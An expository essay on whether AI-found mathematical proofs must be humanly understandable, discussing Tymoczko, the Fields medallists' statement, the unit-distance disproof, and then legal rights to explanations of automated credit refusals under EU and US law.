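Two correct results can also differ greatly in what they let other people do. In 1824 Niels Abel proved that no formula made from arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation. A few years later Évariste Galois showed how to tell which equations do have such a formula from the symmetries among their solutions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

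### Must a person be able to survey a proof?

Philosophers took up the question after a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours on any flat map. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to well over a thousand special cases, which a computer then checked.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through one from beginning to end and see that it worked. Nobody had done this for the computer's part of the four-color proof. Tymoczko didn't doubt the theorem, but thought that anyone who accepted it was relying partly on a kind of experiment and had changed what "proof" means. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who trust a genius called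 Simon so completely that "Simon says" counts as a justification. People have better grounds for trusting a computer than for trusting Simon, but they are evidence about how computers behave, which used to have no place in a proof.

Mathematicians mostly accepted computer-assisted proofs. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, and 12 referees spent four years on it. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right but couldn't check all the computer calculations. A leading journal published it anyway. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes such episodes as moving mathematics towards the standards of natural science, which accepts both theoretical arguments and well-run experiments.

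De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should now insist on something close to Tymoczko's condition. Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. A proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, they can check it themselves.
2. To play this role, a proof must be intelligible and shareable, so that experts can grasp its ideas and explain them to one another.
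3. A machine can check a formal proof that is neither.
4. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives people no insight into why it is true.
5. It therefore lacks what mathematicians most want from a proof.

Much depends on what "in principle" means in the first step. If it allows unlimited time, a person could check all 17 million lines of the Riemann archive by hand, since checking each one only requires applying fixed rules. If it means what one person can manage in a career, it also excludes some human mathematics, such as the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is thousands of pages long and which no single mathematician can fully absorb. A more reasonable version would require that, for every part of a proof, somebody understand it and be able to explain it to others. The classification meets that condition fairly well, but the Riemann proof does not yet.

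The second step is weaker than it looks. Ordinary proofs skip steps and contain small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede point out, so readers need to understand the ideas to tell a harmless gap from one that invalidates the proof. A formal proof has no gaps, and a reader can check it without understanding the ideas. Intelligibility was therefore necessary for checking proofs only while they were informal. De Toffoli and Duede warn that formal proofs don't rule out every error either, but this is a reason to improve checkers and read definitions carefully, and it doesn't show that the proof itself has to be intelligible.

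Insight can be valuable whether or not a proof needs it to be convincing. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. It isn't sufficient because a computer can produce endless correct proofs of pointless statements. Leonhard Euler's work on infinite sums shows why it isn't necessary either, since mathematicians learned a great deal from his results even though no referee today would accept his methods.

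### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accepted that AI could solve major open problems, but they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. The solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a large number of "true" and "false" verdicts will disrupt this process.

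Tao had explained how a proxy can fail in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture that summer. Solving problems, developing techniques and training students used to go together, so mathematicians could reward the first and expect to get the others too. If somebody pursues the first as hard as possible, the link can break. Tao divides the full job into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
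2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone writes it up clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters textbooks in its most natural form, with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof".

AI has sped up the first two stages most, so proofs pile up before the third. In August Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and one appeared three months later.

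Better writing by AI might not fully solve the problem. Tao thinks a proof can be too slick, making its hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. A human author who struggled with a step usually leaves traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Tao learned to think like the mathematician Jean Bourgain partly by working through Bourgain's difficult papers.

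Not every mathematician agrees that understanding comes first. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum between people who solve problems in order to understand and people who seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but finds the complaint awkward, because universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers for decades and can hardly blame machines for producing a lot of them.

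The medallists' claim is therefore partly about values, and no evidence can settle that part. Tao also makes the factual claim that many applications of mathematics become possible only after people have fully digested the theory behind them. The training data for AI systems came from the same process. This argument should persuade even those who care only about results, at least while people are the ones who apply the theory. It would be weaker if AI systems could build on one another's unreadable proofs just as well.

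### Using truths that nobody can explain

The other reply to the declaration came from Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, so a verified machine proof simply gives them more to work with.

The Riemann hypothesis supports his point. Long before the proof, mathematicians had shown that many other statements would follow from it. Lowell Schoenfeld proved one of these in 1976. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, by less than

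√x · ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. For x = 10⁴⁰, there are about 10³⁸ primes, and the formula puts the estimate within 3.7 × 10²⁰ of the true number. Anyone can now use that bound without an "if", and it makes no difference whether they know why the hypothesis holds.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, makes a similar case in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Most people would be appalled if cancer researchers turned down a cure that AI could find in weeks because they valued the slow human process of looking for one. He argues that turning down AI solutions to mathematical problems would be just as appalling if those problems matter to the public, and that if they don't, it is hard to see why the public should pay for the work.

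This is a good answer to people who want to keep AI away from certain problems. But someone can welcome the cure and still want to know how it works, perhaps because a related disease may need a different drug. Juhász has in mind an AI that produces a proof people can read and generalise, so his argument has little bearing on proofs they can't.

### Readable versions still to be found

Letovsky, who proposed measuring proofs by their size relative to a shared library, suggests that an unreadable proof found by an AI system is only one of many equivalent proofs, and that some of the others may be much easier to understand.

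*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI systems tended to rebuild arguments from basic facts where people would cite a well-known theorem. Replacing those arguments with citations may make the proofs shorter. But not all AI proofs are hard to read. Physics World reports that a language model solved one of Paul Erdős's problems, open for 60 years, with a new approach that took less than a page.

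The best-documented case of people reworking an AI proof involves another Erdős problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point far from the edge of a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 (counting every order and sign). Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1. Using better choices than 65, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/ln ln n) pairs for some constant c. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

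In 2026 an internal model at OpenAI proved him wrong. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, then published a shorter version that nine mathematicians had worked through, simplified and slightly generalised. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi. The proof replaces these numbers with larger number systems, in which each number has f complex coordinates instead of one.
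2. Let U be the set of numbers whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. Take the numbers in a bounded region and plot one coordinate of each as a point in the plane. Adding a member of U to a number moves its point by exactly one unit, so each such move within the region gives a pair.
3. Suppose that U has at least uᶠ members. If R is the size of the region, and v and δ describe how the numbers are spaced, then

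   2 × pairs ≥ (πuR² / 4vδ²)ᶠ and points ≤ (9R² / δ²)ᶠ.

4. Taking logarithms makes f cancel:

   ln(2 × pairs) / ln(points) ≥ ln(πuR² / 4vδ²) / ln(9R² / δ²).

The right-hand side is more than 1 whenever u > 36v/π. Number theory from the 1960s provides systems in which f grows without limit while u, v and δ stay fixed, with u large enough.

The exponent therefore stays above 1 by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of points grows. In the worked example, that amount is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

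To make U large, the model had used many different primes, which required delicate balancing in step 5. After reading the model's proof, Will Sawin saw that a single prime would do if it appeared to a high enough power, and this led to much of the simplification. The group also traced the main ideas to earlier papers. Melanie Matchett Wood, a member of the group, complained that the model's paper had not properly cited this closely related work.

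Checking the argument required experts in number theory, several of whom had known little or nothing about the problem. People at OpenAI had already used another AI tool to improve the model's write-up, and Arul Shankar thought the result was quite well written. The finished argument is a few pages long, and readers need only a first or second course in graduate number theory to follow it. Victor Wang thought this was why the checking had gone smoothly, and that people might have been less willing to take the time if the argument had been longer.

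Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught anyone something new about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is far more useful in this kind of geometry than people had suspected. But it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have needed.

Gowers suggested a way to measure how hard a proof is that fits well with Buzzard's idea of understanding. Suppose the shortest hint that lets an expert rebuild a proof is k bits long, and the rebuilding takes time t. Then the difficulty is something like

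2ᵏ + t,

because an expert without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might cost a single bit. (It should perhaps count for more here, since almost everyone believed the conjecture.) Gowers guessed that the unit-distance proof needs only a short list of such hints. If so, an expert can carry the idea around and regenerate the rest. Nobody has turned this into a working test, but it would measure understanding more directly than the length of a proof does.

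The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to whether people can understand its argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit-distance proof with 14,831 lines, and another version has about 33,000. Both assume two older theorems. A few pages of ideas can therefore correspond to tens of thousands of lines of code, so the size of the Riemann archive doesn't show that its argument is beyond human understanding.

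The Riemann proof is still a much harder case, because its readers began with a four-page note and an archive of code, whereas Alon and colleagues began with a readable paper. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and locates the real difficulty in one estimate about sums over primes. The steps from that estimate to the hypothesis are well understood. The guide shows readers where to look, but the estimate draws on several advanced areas of number theory. Many people want an explanation. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Letovsky's suggestion may be right for this proof, but it can't be right for every theorem, because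 some short statements have only enormous proofs.

A separate human proof could also provide the explanation. When Alpöge released the AI proof, it emerged that Alessandro Masullo had a draft proof that had been under review for months. Eve (2026), a humanities scholar, commented that the AI proof gives people "just an answer", while Masullo's would mean that humans understood it. Eve doesn't expect to understand it personally but still cares whether anyone does, which shows that people can value an explanation they will never read.

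### Deciding what to prove

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) thinks mathematicians should worry less about what AI can prove and more about what they want from mathematics. Most true theorems have no practical use, so their importance depends on how much people value them. When proofs were hard to find, solving a famous problem settled most questions about importance. Now mathematicians have to argue openly about which results matter. Some will favour understanding, others sport, teaching or applications, and Braverman would let the community decide how to combine them. Critics may call this moving the goalposts, but he replies that moving them is the job, just as appraisers would have to revalue gold if someone invented alchemy.

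His argument shows that people can keep control of a subject without finding the proofs themselves, but not that they can do so without understanding any. To choose a good question, people have to know what earlier answers meant and what remains puzzling. Bloom, for example, could judge what the unit-distance proof had contributed only because he had followed it. Braverman seems to accept this, since he says that the community is a credible judge only if plenty of people are doing the work. Mathematicians can therefore keep control while leaving many proofs unread, as they always have, provided they understand some.

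### Why a refused applicant might deserve reasons

Someone who can't find out why a lender turned them down may lose a home, which is a greater loss than the insight someone misses by not following the Riemann proof. Suppose 95 per cent of a lender's rejections are correct. Then about 50 of every 1,000 rejected applicants would have repaid. The 95 per cent figure doesn't identify those 50, so it does little to explain any one applicant's rejection.

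An applicant called Maria might want reasons for several purposes, which call for different information:

- **To correct the data.** The lender may have recorded someone else's missed payment under her name. She needs to know what information the lender used.
- **To contest the decision.** The information may be right but unfair or unlawful to use, or there may be special circumstances. She needs to know what counted against her.
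- **To change the outcome.** She may be willing to pay off a debt and apply again. She needs to know what change would be enough.

Pursuing the first two purposes can expose mistakes, so they overlap with the usual reason for wanting to understand a system. But a system that is accurate overall can still be wrong about Maria, and a correct prediction can rest on something a lender has no right to consider. The third purpose applies even if the lender got everything right.

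### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found the customer's credit inadequate.

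The court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

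This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in that it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has serious adverse effects, the person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

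Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in a different chapter from Article 86, but they include the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk, so a lender might argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then.

Article 13, which is also among the postponed rules, comes closest to requiring an understandable system. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. A bank could meet that standard with good instructions and a clear statement of what a score means, even if nobody could follow the calculation.

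In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary says that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. A typical reason is that card balances are too high compared with credit limits. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the regulation, said in guidance that lenders are not exempt when their algorithms are too complex for them to explain.

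If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, a second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets that person get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

| Rule | Must the system be understandable? | What must the applicant be able to get? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | No | An understandable account of how their data led to the result |
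| AI Act, Article 86 | No | An understandable account of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Only enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output | Nothing |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | The principal reasons for the refusal |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, right to dispute errors | No | The data in their credit report |

None of these rules prohibits a lender from using an opaque system. But a lender can't lawfully use a system for decisions that require reasons if it can't work out why the system refused someone, so the rules still influence which systems lenders choose.

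### Would a surrogate's reasons be good enough?

A lender with an opaque system might fit a surrogate to it and take the reasons for decisions from the surrogate. Suppose again that the past applicants with incomes above £30,000 were exactly those who owned homes. If the system decides on home ownership, a surrogate with the rule "refuse anyone with an income of £30,000 or less" matches every past decision but is unfaithful to the system.

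Maria earns £27,000 and owns a flat, but the lender's file wrongly lists her as a renter. The system rejects her loan application, and the lender tells her that her income is too low.

This reason serves none of the three purposes for her. She checks the income on file, finds it correct and doesn't learn about the real mistake. She can't object to the use of home ownership because she doesn't know that it mattered. If she reapplies after finding a job that pays £32,000, the system will refuse her again. A faithful reason ("your file says that you rent") would have let her fix the problem with a phone call.

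The lender would probably also break the law. The EU court used the words "actually applied", and the US commentary refers to factors actually considered. Article 86 is less explicit, but a false reason could hardly be a meaningful explanation of the main elements of a decision. A surrogate that matches every recorded decision does not protect the lender, because the duty covers the reasons as well as the result.

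The lender could have found the right reason without understanding the system. It could resubmit Maria's application with a higher income, which would change nothing, and then with home ownership, which would get her approved. These two queries produce the kind of statement that the EU court said might be enough. An applicant who wants to change the outcome needs nothing more, as long as the lender doesn't replace the system before they apply again.

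The queries won't always single out one reason. If either £4,000 more income or £2,000 less debt would have secured a loan, both statements are true and the lender can choose which to mention. US law allows some choice even when a lender uses a simple scorecard. The official commentary accepts more than one way to select the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, and another compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Here is an invented example:

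| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 20 | 21 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant's biggest shortfall is in time in the current job (12 points, against 10 for income). Compared with all applicants, it is in income (18 points, against 14 for time in the job). Both lists of reasons are faithful to the scorecard, but they put different reasons first. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so a lender has to estimate them. This gives the lender even more room to choose, and it might be tempted to pick reasons that sound acceptable.

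The reasons for a single decision also can't show whether a system treats one group worse than another. Maria may learn that her debts were too high without learning that the lender approves other people with the same debts. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want action more than an explanation, and that outside audits might serve them better. An auditor with black-box access can submit thousands of paired applications that differ in one respect and compare the results, which no applicant could do alone. But an audit of the whole system wouldn't have told Maria that her file was wrong.
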